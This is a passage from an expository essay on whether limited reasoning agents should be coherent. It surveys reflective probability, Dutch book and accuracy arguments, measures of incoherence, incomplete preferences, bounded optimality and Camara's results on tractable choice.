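The function can't have exact knowledge of itself. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 1". If the probability is below 1, a function with exact self-knowledge is certain of that, so it is certain of G, and the probability is 1 after all. If the probability is 1, the function is certain that it is 1, so it gives G a probability of 0. Christiano and his co-authors therefore require only approximate self-knowledge. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

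if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

The quotation marks turn φ into a name for the sentence, so that sentences in the language can refer to it. If the probability of φ is 0.7, the system is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it need not be certain that the probability is exactly 0.7.

*Walkthrough of definability of truth* applies the formula to a class of sentences that includes Caie's S. If the system gave S a probability above 0.5, it would be certain of that fact, and hence certain that S was false. If it gave S a probability below 0.5, it would be certain that S was true. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.5. The system knows its probability for S to any number of decimal places but can't tell whether the value is slightly below 0.5. This approximate self-knowledge lets it coherently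 assign 0.5 to both S and not-S, but its squared error is still 0.5.

Christiano and his co-authors proved with a fixed-point theorem that such a probability function exists, but the proof gives no way to compute it. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that a coherent system obeying the formula must assign probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys a version of the formula stated in its own language.

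Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 to deal with agents that predict one another. If two agents each try to predict the other by running its program, each run contains another run, and neither ever finishes. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary source of answers to questions that no program can settle, such as whether any given program will eventually stop. Unlike an ordinary oracle, a reflective oracle can answer such questions about programs that consult it, because it answers at random wherever a definite answer would make itself wrong.

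As Demski and Garrabrant explain, reflective oracles let agents treat each other as ordinary parts of the world. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, each player can know that the other plays each move with probability one third, and neither gains anything from knowing it. Mutual prediction therefore need not be contradictory. But agents with reflective oracles need unlimited processing power and know all the consequences of their beliefs, so no physical agent could be built this way.

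### Which decisions these limits affect

The answers to most practical questions do not depend on what the agent thinks. A forecast does not change whether it rains, and the best move in a chess position is the same whether or not the player finds it. An agent gets such questions wrong because it lacks information or because the calculation is too hard.

An agent can often predict correctly even when its prediction changes the outcome. Suppose a traffic app announces what share of drivers will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge when the announced share is high. If an announcement of x leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.6x, the app can announce 50 percent and be right. But if the response jumps, so that everyone uses the bridge after an announcement below 50 percent and nobody uses it otherwise, no announcement can be correct. An opponent who can predict the agent and wants to prove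 it wrong creates the same difficulty, which is why it helps to be unpredictable in rock-paper-scissors.

The Löbian obstacle affects only an agent that demands proof. People hire colleagues and leave work for their future selves because of past performance, and accept some risk of disappointment. This approach is less satisfactory over a long chain of successors because the risk accumulates. If each successor has an independent one-in-a-million chance of losing the original goal, the chance that the goal is lost is about 0.1 percent after a thousand successors and 63 percent after a million. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about research on tiling agents, considers the obstacle important for AI that repeatedly improves itself until it reaches superintelligence. For less ambitious systems, the commenter would rather study designs in which the top level of the learning algorithm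 stays fixed, so that the agent never has to approve a replacement for it.

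## The view that agents should come as close to consistency as they can

Defenders of the traditional view accept that no limited agent can test all its beliefs for consistency, but they answer that a standard can be out of reach and still be worth approaching. In 1996 the philosopher Lyle Zynda compared the agent to a machinist with a drawing of a perfect cylinder. No lathe can make one, but the machinist can still use the drawing to judge which of two parts is better, and it gives the factory a reason to buy a better lathe. The comparison works only if coming closer to coherence benefits the agent, as a rounder part runs better in its machine.

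### The practical case

Joyce (2009) traces the practical argument to Frank Ramsey, de Finetti and Savage, who held that incoherent credences lead people to make self-defeating choices. To the objection that an agent can decline to gamble, Ramsey replied that people bet all their lives. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if that seemed unlikely enough. On this account, a Dutch book only exposes a fault that could make the agent lose money or time anywhere.

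De Finetti also had an argument that needs no bets. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty equal to the squared error of each credence. If the credences are incoherent, a different set would have given a smaller total penalty whatever happens. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane note in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence* that de Finetti's two arguments lead to the same concept of coherence. Savage's theory starts from preferences alone, so it applies even to an agent that never thinks in numbers.

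The AI researcher Steve Omohundro turned this advice into a prediction. In papers from 2007 and 2008, he argued that a system whose choices do not maximise expected utility has "vulnerabilities" that waste its resources, and that a system able to improve its own program has a reason to remove them. Yudkowsky, who agrees, argues that many theorems with different starting points lead to expected utility, and that no rival theory has comparable support. In his view, an agent that departs from expected utility will sooner or later do something like pay a cent to flip a switch and another cent to flip it back. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more cautious claim that coherence arguments describe a pressure on advanced AI.

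### The accuracy argument

The rain bettor, with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, can reduce its error by lowering both by 0.1, even if it knows nothing about the weather.

| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Squared error if it rains | Squared error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.1225 + 0.2025 = 0.325 | 0.4225 + 0.3025 = 0.725 |
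| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Moving to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the squared error by 0.02 whether or not it rains. On a graph with the credence in rain on one axis and the credence in no rain on the other, the coherent pairs form a straight line from (1, 0), a wet day, to (0, 1), a dry day. The squared error is the squared distance from the agent's pair of credences to the end that matches the actual weather. The shortest route from an incoherent point to the line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, taking that route brings the agent closer to both ends.

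The same holds for incoherent credences in any number of statements, except statements like Caie's, whose truth depends on the agent's own credence. A coherent set of credences has no alternative that is more accurate whatever happens.

The argument depends on how one measures error. If error is the plain distance from the truth, unsquared, then the pairs (0.7, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4) both have an error of 0.8 on a wet day and 1.2 on a dry one, so the repair does not reduce the error. Defenders reply that plain distance is a bad measure because it rewards exaggeration. Someone who thinks rain is 60 percent likely expects an error of 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x from announcing a credence of x, which is lowest when x is 1. With squared error, the expected error is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which is lowest when x is 0.6. Measures are called strictly proper if announcing one's actual credence always gives a lower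 expected error than announcing any other, and the accuracy argument works for a wide class of them.

### Measuring incoherence

The size of a sure loss is a poor measure of incoherence, because a bookmaker can double it by doubling the bets. In *Measures of incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002) therefore divide the loss by the size of the bets and take the highest ratio that any combination of bets can reach. The rain bettor loses 20 cents on two tickets with a prize of $1 each, so its rate of incoherence is 0.20 ÷ 2 = 0.1.

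Other divisors are just as defensible. Dividing by the largest prize gives 0.2, and dividing by the most the agent could lose on each ticket, $0.70 + $0.50, gives 0.17. The choice of divisor can change which of two agents is more incoherent. Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.1 in each of eleven mutually exclusive events, and another has 0.51 in rain and 0.51 in no rain. On one-dollar tickets, the first is sure to lose at least 10 cents and the second is sure to lose 2 cents. The second is more incoherent per dollar of total prizes (0.01 against about 0.009), but the first is more incoherent per dollar of the largest prize (0.1 against 0.02).

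The choice of divisor can matter a great deal when the error is about mathematics. Suppose a remote digit of π is not 7, and an agent buys a ticket that wins a prize if it is. The agent is sure to lose whatever it pays. If the divisor is the most the agent could lose, any credence above zero that the digit is 7 has the maximum rate of 1, so a credence of 0.001 counts as just as bad as one of 0.9. If the divisor is the prize, the rates are 0.001 and 0.9, which seems much more sensible. *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) proposes using such rates as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics, in answer to Savage's puzzle about computing digits.

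Schervish and colleagues also applied their measure to the common scientific habit of testing every hypothesis at the 5 percent level, however precise the data are. They consider a statistician who must decide whether a quantity is 0 or 1 and regards the two possible mistakes as equally bad. If the measurement has a standard deviation of 1, preferring the 5 percent test to the 10 percent test makes sense only if the probability that the quantity is 0 is at least 0.72. If the standard deviation is 2, preferring the 5 percent test to the 1 percent test makes sense only if that probability is at most 0.70. The instrument's precision is no evidence about the quantity, so the two preferences conflict. The rate of incoherence is about 0.02 for this pair of choices and 0.08 for the worst pair with the same two instruments.

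The other main approach measures how far the agent's credences are from the nearest coherent ones. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*, compares this approach with the betting measures. With squared distance, the rain bettor's incoherence is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. Moving to the nearest coherent credences would also reduce the agent's squared error, and the guaranteed reduction is exactly this amount. The same equality holds for any set of credences, so squared distance from coherence measures how much accuracy an agent is certain to lose by being incoherent.

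### When coming closer helps

De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, found that certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. The safe way is to move in a straight line toward the nearest coherent credences. Every step along that line helps. In the middle row of the rain bettor's table, for example, going half the distance secures three quarters of the gain. A limited agent can therefore become more accurate even if it never becomes fully coherent.

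Other routes to coherence carry no such guarantee. If the rain bettor moved from 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.3 and 0.7, it would become coherent, but its squared error on a wet day would rise from 0.34 to 0.98. Finding the safe route also takes computation. Calculating an agent's distance from coherence is at least as hard as testing whether it is coherent, because the agent is coherent exactly when that distance is zero.

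An agent that cannot find the nearest coherent credences is likely to fix conflicts one at a time, which can leave it further from coherence. Suppose an agent knows that a match will go ahead if and only if it stays dry. Its credences are 0.7 in rain, 0.3 in no rain, 0.7 that the match is off and 0.7 that it is on. The agent notices that the last two add up to 1.4, and lowers its credence that the match is off to 0.3. Each pair now adds up to 1, but the agent thinks both that rain is likely and that the match will probably go ahead. Its squared distance from coherence has risen from 0.12 to 0.16. Lowering its credence that the match is on to 0.3 instead would have removed the inconsistency, but the agent could not have known which credence to change by looking at that pair alone. Lowering both to 0.5 would have reduced the distance to 0.04.

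Babic (2021), in *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, points out that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for learning from evidence, can also make an incoherent agent less coherent. For example, a doctor has a credence of 0.1 that a test will be positive, 0.06 that it will be positive and the patient ill, and 0.06 that it will be positive and the patient healthy. The last two should add up to 0.1, so the discrepancy is 0.02. When the test comes back positive, the doctor follows the rule and divides both by 0.1. She now has a credence of 0.6 that the patient is ill and 0.6 that the patient is healthy. These should add up to 1, so the discrepancy has grown to 0.2.

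Even the safe route can be a mistake for an agent that has evidence. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, discusses a man called Joshua who knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads. His credence is 0.2 in heads, which is right, and 0.2 in tails, which is not. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving there cuts his squared error from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands. But suppose he has to choose between these options:

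| Option | Heads | Tails | Average at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

If Joshua consults his credence in heads before the repair, he chooses G. Once the repair raises that credence above one third, he chooses F, and his expected payoff falls from 4.6 to 3.8. He would do better to leave his credence in heads alone and raise his credence in tails to 0.8. This repair doesn't guarantee greater accuracy, since his squared error would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, but at the true chances his average error is only 0.32. Moving to the nearest coherent credences is sound advice for an agent that doesn't know which of its credences is wrong. An agent that knows more should use that knowledge, which will often lead it to different coherent credences.

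### From possible losses to a duty

Konek concludes that susceptibility to Dutch books is a practical defect but a bad measure of how well credences guide action, because credences can be coherent but useless, like the desert forecaster's. He proposes measuring the practical value of credences by the quality of the decisions based on them. If this measure is similar enough to the measure of accuracy, some way of moving towards coherence is sure to improve both accuracy and practical value, so the traditional view's general strategy still works.

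A duty to repair inconsistencies would also have to take account of the time and effort that repair takes. If searching for conflicts would set back an agent's aims more than the losses it is likely to prevent, the agent does better not to search. This holds even if, as Ramsey remarked, a traveller who goes to the station is betting that the train will run. The railway has not chosen that bet to exploit a conflict in her credences, and her journey depends mostly on whether the one credence she consults is accurate. We would need evidence to know how often real opponents exploit inconsistency.

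The exploitation argument is strongest for an agent that faces many decisions, has capable opponents and can repair itself easily. Omohundro and Yudkowsky had roughly these conditions in mind. But their conclusion concerns the agent's preferences as well as its credences, and a Dutch book alone is not enough to support it.

### The objection from incomplete preferences

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) argues that the theorems usually cited for this conclusion don't establish it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem links their axioms to expected utility but doesn't concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain only credences. The complete class theorem shows that policies that don't maximise expected utility are needlessly bad, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

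Thornley's main target is completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it values them equally or because it has no settled way to compare them. Adding a small bonus to one of them distinguishes the two cases. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it holds eleven. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this second kind of missing preference a preferential gap, and an agent that has one violates completeness.

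An agent with a gap in its preferences can be exploited if it accepts every trade it does not mind. It might swap the egg for the album and then the album for the egg minus a dollar, which would leave it a dollar poorer. But its preferences do not force it to make both trades. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

Thornley shows that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can reason backwards from them. If the policy did require this, the agent would have to reject an option because it is worse than one it turned down earlier, and take something even worse. Everything on offer would then be worse than the earlier option. An agent that foresaw this would have taken the earlier option and never reached the choice.

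Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that every theorem has assumptions and that it is easy to prove a theorem of the kind Thornley says does not exist. Shah's example was that if an agent always names a price for a swap and nobody can pump it for money, its preferences are not circular. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding circular preferences is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. The two largely agree on the substance. Shah had already argued that coherence alone doesn't show that an AI will pursue goals, and that the case for expecting it to do so has to rest on other grounds.

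Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that rationality requires completeness, using money pumps to support the claim. He considers his arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence compelling, but concedes that for continuity he has only something close to a money pump. Thornley notes that the arguments for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they fail if completeness does.

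A more troublesome reply is that an agent with incomplete preferences misses opportunities. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth withdrew his earlier view that such preferences are harmless. An agent might prefer pepperoni pizza to mushroom but be unable to compare anchovy with mushroom. If it has a mushroom pizza and refuses to swap it for anchovy, it never gets the next offer, which is to swap anchovy for pepperoni. By its own preferences, it would have done better to commit to accepting such trades. Wentworth therefore expects agents with incomplete preferences to bind or modify themselves in ways that complete those preferences.

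Thornley answers that an agent that foresees both offers can accept them, and that one that doesn't foresee them never learns what it missed, so it is under no pressure to change. He grants that a far-sighted designer might complete a short-sighted agent's preferences in advance. But this helps only if the designer can tell which offers are more likely. Suppose that half the time choosing anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, and the other half choosing mushroom would lead to an offer of a better anchovy pizza. An agent that picks mushroom with probability p misses the better pizza with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is.

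Over a single run of trades, an agent that follows Thornley's policy may gradually complete its preferences and so end up looking like a maximiser of expected utility, as some critics object. But separate copies of the agent that each make one choice would not look like one when taken together. All of them would take the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. Some would take the album over the egg with a dollar, and others would take the egg alone over the album. None of the copies loses anything by its choice, but no fixed utilities fit the pattern. The album would have to be worth at least as much as the egg with a dollar and no more than the egg alone.

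Other work supports the idea that agents with incomplete preferences can choose sensibly. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, point out that such preferences are very common in ordinary life and argue for revising decision theory to cover them. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, examine tests like the one with the extra dollar and conclude that the gaps these tests reveal need not be a problem for rational choice.

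Thornley's objection defeats the claim that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid sure losses. But an agent that forgets what it turned down and cannot foresee which offers are coming can still suffer such losses. Thornley would blame them on the agent's ignorance and not on its preferences, but the agent still loses a dollar. It could protect itself by adopting a complete ranking, however arbitrary, but it would then have to treat the wedding album as worth some exact number of dollars and sell it to anyone who offered a dollar more.

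## The view that the best limited agent may be inconsistent

Some computer scientists, economists and psychologists count an inconsistency in a limited agent as a fault only if some other program that the agent could run would do better. Their attitude is like that of a factory owner who, unlike Zynda's machinist, cares less about whether each part matches the drawing than about which way of running an old lathe earns the most by Friday. The owner might accept some uneven cylinders if correcting them would delay the rest of the order.

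### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian (1995) point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that a chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. It would lose on time under tournament rules. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every moment, which no program can provide because choosing takes time. Working out the best sequence of calculations before each move also takes time, so it doesn't solve the problem.

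Russell and Subramanian therefore look for the best program instead of the best action. For a machine M and a set of environments E, a program is bounded-optimal if it maximises

V(l, M, E)

over all the programs l that M can run. V is the average utility of what happens when M runs l, weighted by the probability of each environment. The designer supplies the utility function, and the program itself need not contain any utilities or credences. A computer with eight megabytes of program memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected score against a given set of grandmasters.

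Their main illustration is a machine that reads the address on each letter and has to drop the letter into a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose the machine has three reading procedures, with these running times and expected rewards:

| Procedure | Seconds | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Quick | 2 | 0.2 |
| Medium | 5 | 0.5 |
| Slow | 7 | 0.7 |

If the next letter always arrives after six seconds, the best program runs only the medium procedure. Suppose instead that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slow procedure finishes in time on only 30 percent of letters and earns 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Running the quick procedure and then the medium one earns 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The medium procedure alone earns the same, and no program earns more. A machine that runs both may send two identical letters to different bins if the next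 letter arrives after three seconds in one case and eight in the other. It could avoid this by always using the quick answer, but it would then earn only 0.16.

The idea of bounded optimality is somewhat older. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) describes a computer in an intensive-care unit that has to estimate the probability of a condition before deciding on a costly treatment. More computing makes the estimate more precise, but the patient is struggling to breathe, so the answer loses value with every minute of delay. The computer should stop when further precision is no longer worth the wait.

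Horvitz compares random simulation, which improves slowly but becomes more precise in the end, with a model that gives a useful answer sooner because it leaves out the less important connections between symptoms and diseases. Simulation is better while the patient is fairly stable, but the simplified model is better if the patient suddenly gets worse. The computer should then use the simplified model's estimate even if it conflicts with what the computer's full medical knowledge implies.

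In 2020 the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out a version of this approach for studying people, called resource-rational analysis. The researcher specifies the problem a person is solving, the mental operations available, and the time and effort each operation takes. The researcher then works out which strategy best balances accuracy against time and effort, and compares the behavior it would produce with what people do. An apparent bias may turn out to result from the best strategy.

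### What thinking is worth

Metareasoning is deciding what to think about and for how long. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. An agent that can't tell which should take A, because B is worth only 8 on average. If an analysis would reveal B's value, the agent could take B when it is worth 16 and A otherwise, for an average of ½ × 16 + ½ × 10 = 13. The analysis adds 3 to the average, so the agent should do it only if the time and computation it uses are worth less than 3.

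Suppose B is in fact worth 16. If the analysis would lower the agent's total by 2, the agent does it and picks B. If it would lower the total by 4, the agent skips it and picks A. An observer who doesn't know the size of this reduction sees a reversal of preference.

The agent could avoid such reversals by adopting a fixed habit, but it would do worse. If thinking is equally likely to reduce the payoff by 2 or by 4, the flexible agent averages 11 when the reduction is 2 and 10 when it is 4, or 10.5 overall. An agent that always takes A averages 10, and so does one that always does the analysis (11 when the reduction is 2 and 9 when it is 4).

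Defenders of the traditional view can accept this example. If the description of each option includes the time and effort of thinking, the agent is maximising expected utility and its preferences never changed. But if the analysis is a calculation, the agent's credences violate the axioms, like those of Savage's bettor on the digit of π.

### Charging for computation

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, describe a general model of this kind. The agent chooses an algorithm, and its utility depends on both the payoff and the algorithm's complexity. Complexity can mean running time, memory use or even how hard the algorithm is to think of. The expected utility of an algorithm is

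Σ Pr(s, t) × u(s, t, a, c)

where s is the state of the world, t is the input, a is the action the algorithm produces and c is its complexity in that case. Some of the states are mathematically impossible, such as one in which 15 is prime. The model needs them because a limited agent can be unsure about arithmetic.

In one example from Halpern and colleagues, an agent is asked whether a number below 2⁴⁰ is prime. It wins $1,000 for a correct answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one and gets $1 for passing. They expect many people without a computer to pass unless the answer is obvious. But if the numbers are random, fewer than 4 percent of them are prime, so an agent that always answers "not prime" earns an average of about $925 per question without any calculation. It gets every prime wrong, but a perfect test would add only about $75 per question.

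Accounting for the resources that computation uses also changes the value of information. Suppose a safe contains a secret worth $1 million to the agent, and its combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits doesn't change the agent's beliefs about the secret, so a standard calculation assigns those digits no value. But if the agent can try one combination per second, knowing them cuts the longest possible search from about 35,000 years to 12 days.

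Halpern and colleagues use the model to explain why people give too much weight to first impressions. Suppose a juror earns $1 for a correct verdict and pays 5 cents for each report she reads, and each report is right three times out of four. Her best strategy is to stop as soon as one side is two reports ahead, because her verdict is then 90 percent likely to be right and further reading would cost more than it is worth.

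Two jurors who follow this strategy can reach opposite verdicts from the same file. Suppose the first report points to guilt and the next five point to innocence. One juror starts with a suspicion of guilt as strong as one report. After the first report, guilt is two reports ahead, so she stops and convicts. The other starts with an equally strong leaning toward innocence. The first report cancels it, so she reads two more and acquits. If they had read the whole file, both would have acquitted.

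Limits on memory can have similar effects. Halpern and colleagues describe work by the economist Andrea Wilson on agents that have only a few memory states and must eventually judge whether the world is in a good or bad condition. The best such agent ignores all but the two most informative signals. Once it reaches its highest or lowest memory state, it rarely leaves, so the order of the evidence can determine its conclusion. An agent with unlimited memory would use all the signals, and their order would make no difference.

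An agent with little memory can still do well. In one simulation, a risky action pays 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones, a safe action pays nothing, and conditions change about once in a thousand rounds. An agent that always knew the current conditions would average 0.5 per round. A simple program with five memory states averages more than 0.4, and one with two states averages more than 0.15.

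### Many related choices

In these examples, the agent has few options and can easily work out the best strategy. *Computationally Tractable Choice* (Camara, 2021) studies agents that face many related choices, such as an investor with dozens of assets or a shopper with hundreds of products.

In Camara's model, an agent makes n choices, each from its own short menu. It can combine the options in any way, and each option yields a possibly random amount between 0 and 1. With two options per choice, a list of all the options has only 2n entries, but there are 2ⁿ combinations. The agent's way of choosing is tractable only if it is fast relative to the length of the list, which rules out trying every combination. Camara calls choices rational if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function, which makes them coherent in the sense used here.

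His first theorem concerns symmetric preferences, which treat amounts from different choices as interchangeable. An investor usually doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from, for instance. Camara proves that if P differs from NP, an agent whose choices are coherent, tractable and symmetric must have a utility function that is a sum of separate parts:

u(x) = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)

Such an agent can make each choice without considering the others, which is called narrow choice bracketing. If the agent cares only about its total income, the theorem also implies that it must be risk-neutral. An investor who dislikes risk to her total income therefore can't always follow her preferences, unless she can solve problems for which nobody expects a tractable method.

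The proof shows that an agent that could quickly maximize any other symmetric utility function could also quickly solve a known hard problem. Imagine a host who has to make many yes-or-no decisions about a party. Each guest has two wishes, such as candles and no garlic, and is happy if at least one comes true. Making as many guests as possible happy is NP-hard. Now suppose each decision is a choice between two tickets, and one guest will be drawn at random. The "yes" ticket for candles wins if that guest wanted candles, and the "no" ticket wins if they wanted none. For an agent that wants at least one winning ticket, the chance of getting one equals the share of guests its choices would make happy. If it could always pick the best tickets quickly, it could also quickly plan the best party. Camara constructs a similar translation for every symmetric utility function that isn't a sum of separate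 parts.

Without symmetry, the agent has more freedom. Suppose someone has to choose between Los Angeles and Chicago and then decide whether to buy each of thirty products, such as petrol and snow boots. The value of each product depends on the city but not on the other products. There are about two billion combinations, but she can decide on the thirty purchases for each city separately and then compare the two plans, which takes only 61 comparisons in total. Camara calls this method dynamic choice bracketing.

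Camara describes which preferences are simple enough using a diagram with a dot for each choice. He draws a line between two dots if the utility function can't be split into one part for each of those two choices when everything else is fixed. The diagram's Hadwiger number is the largest number of dots, all joined to one another, that can be produced by deleting dots or merging joined dots. In the example of the two cities, this number is 2 however many products there are, because every line leads to the choice of city.

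A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of choices, so that doubling the choices adds at most a fixed amount. Camara's second theorem is that coherent and tractable choices must come from a Hadwiger separable utility function. With symmetric preferences, either every pair of dots is joined or none is, so only a utility function that is a sum of separate parts is Hadwiger separable.

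Camara also claims the converse, that the best choices are tractable whenever the utility function is Hadwiger separable. The 2021 version of this claim appears to be too strong. If the choices form a square grid and each interacts only with its neighbours, the Hadwiger number is at most 4, however large the grid. But such choices can encode the problem of finding the lowest-energy state of a flat magnet in a magnetic field, which Francisco Barahona proved NP-hard in 1982. The other theorems don't depend on the converse.

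### Coherent choices with poor results

Camara's last theorem concerns an agent whose aims are too complex for it to pursue exactly. It could choose coherently as if it had simpler aims, or use a rule of thumb that violates the expected-utility axioms. Camara proves that for many objectives, no coherent and tractable rule guarantees any fixed positive fraction of the best possible result as the number of choices grows. A tractable rule that violates the axioms can guarantee at least half of that result.

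In an example based on his proof, a drum holds 102 numbered balls, and an agent makes 100 choices between two tickets. One ticket pays $1 if a particular ball is drawn, a different one of balls 1 to 100 each time. The other always pays $1 if ball 101 or ball 102 is drawn. The agent values its total winnings at their square root, so $100 is worth only ten times as much as $1.

An agent that brackets narrowly always takes the second ticket, because it is twice as likely to win. This gives the agent a 2 in 102 chance of winning $100, for an expected value of about 0.20. The best combination is one ticket of the second kind and 99 of the first, which wins $1 unless the one uncovered ball comes up, for an expected value of about 0.99. Narrow bracketing therefore achieves about 20 percent of the best expected value. With 10,000 choices and 10,002 balls, it achieves about 2 percent.

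Other coherent and tractable agents have the same weakness. By the second theorem, their choices must include a large group that they treat separately, and a set of tickets like this one can exploit that. The proof covers objectives that are symmetric, always increase with each amount and have sufficiently diminishing returns, such as the square root of total income.

Camara's alternative is a greedy rule. The agent goes through the choices in order and picks whichever option does best in combination with those it has already picked, as if all later choices would yield nothing. In the example, the agent first takes a ticket of the second kind. Another ticket of that kind would add less than a ticket on a new ball, so it then takes the other kind 99 times and reaches the best combination. The rule guarantees at least half the best result whenever the objective has diminishing returns and never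 falls as an amount rises.

The greedy rule violates the continuity axiom because it gives earlier choices absolute priority over later ones. Continuity is the axiom that Gustafsson's money pumps support least, so a critic might consider this a minor fault. Camara also describes a rule that violates a more basic requirement, that preferences not vary with the menu. The agent works out both a coherent choice and the greedy choice and takes whichever serves its real objective better. This rule never does worse than the coherent one and still guarantees at least half the best result, but the agent may choose X over Y from one menu and Y over X from another.

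All these results depend on unproven assumptions, some stronger than P ≠ NP. Two of them concern programs that receive "advice", a hint of limited length that depends only on the length of the problem's description.

| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Symmetric preferences require narrow bracketing | P differs from NP |
| Tractable, coherent choices require Hadwiger separability | Solving satisfiability takes exponential time, even with advice |
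| Coherent, tractable choices can guarantee almost nothing | Satisfiability has no tractable solution, even with advice |

The latest public version of the paper is from November 2021. Camara presented the paper at a conference in 2022 and lists it as under revision for the *Journal of Political Economy*.

The theorem about poor results concerns the worst menus and large numbers of choices. With only four choices and six balls, the bracketing agent in the ticket example gets 80 percent of the best result. The model also has no opponent who could exploit the inconsistent rules, so it doesn't show how well they would do against somebody like Gustafsson's dean.

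In *Tractable Choice* (2023), Camara replies to the complaint about worst cases. Suppose a method finds the best option within a minute in 99 percent of cases but needs a year in each of the others. A sensible person would give up on those others after a minute and settle for an adequate option. Camara agrees that this is reasonable but points out that it violates the standard definition of rationality, which requires the best choice every time. He concludes that the definition needs to change.

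### Deciding how to decide

Metareasoning seems to lead to an infinite regress. If an agent has to think about whether an analysis is worthwhile, it may also have to think about whether that thinking is worthwhile, and so on. The economist Barton Lipman modelled this regress in 1991 and found conditions under which adding further levels eventually makes no difference.

In the example with options A and B, the stakes shrink quickly with each further level of reasoning. The analysis is worth 3. Finding out whether doing it takes away 2 or 4 is worth only 0.5, because the flexible agent averages 10.5 and an agent with a fixed habit averages 10. Deciding whether to find this out is worth even less. An agent that stops at any of these levels and follows a habit gives up little. Horvitz also notes that designers will have to limit metareasoning, based on experience or rules of thumb.

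Russell and Subramanian answer that the agent doesn't have to choose its own program. A designer can choose it in advance, and evolution or training can produce a good one. A bounded-optimal agent just runs its program and never has to prove that the program is the best.

This removes the regress from the agent but leaves the designer with a very hard search. Russell and Subramanian admit that they cannot name the best chess program for an eight-megabyte computer, so they also propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. A program meets this standard if, on a computer faster by some fixed factor, it does at least as well on all sufficiently hard problems as any program could on the original computer. For complicated tasks, bounded optimality is as unreachable as coherence, but it is an ideal defined by how good the agent's results are.

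People may not do much metareasoning before they start on a hard problem. Bossaerts (2026), in *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty*, discusses evidence that they don't appear to decide in advance how much effort to spend on a hard choice. Early brain signals also don't correlate with measures of the problem's difficulty. Yet the effort people end up spending does appear to match the difficulty. They may keep working until they find an answer or give up, and this could still be a good program.

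### Whether a cost model can excuse anything

If the agent in the example always picks A, a sympathetic observer can say the analysis must cost more than 3. If it sometimes picks B, the observer can say the cost must have fallen. An observer who can adjust the costs after seeing the choices can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that it is easy to devise a cost model under which an agent would choose a particular simple program.

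The answer is to fix the costs first and then test them on new choices. Suppose an observer explains the agent's failure to analyse B by assuming that the analysis costs 4. If all the payoffs double, A is worth 20, B is worth 0 or 32, and the analysis is worth 6, so the agent should now do it. If it still doesn't, the estimate of the cost was wrong or the agent isn't choosing optimally. Halpern and colleagues also think that experiments can test cost models.

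Some theories leave less room for adjustment because they derive the difficulty of a choice from the options. Shubatt and Yang (2024), for example, propose that two options are easier to compare when their features are more similar or when one is closer to being better in every respect. Camara's theorems assume nothing about the effort of choosing except that choices must be tractable, but they imply little about small numbers of choices, because any single menu is easy for an agent that has memorised the answer.

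A plausible cost model may also show that a bias is a mistake. If each report costs 5 cents, the juror was right to stop reading when one side was two reports ahead. If each costs 2 cents, she should keep reading until one side is three ahead, and her limited resources don't justify stopping at two.

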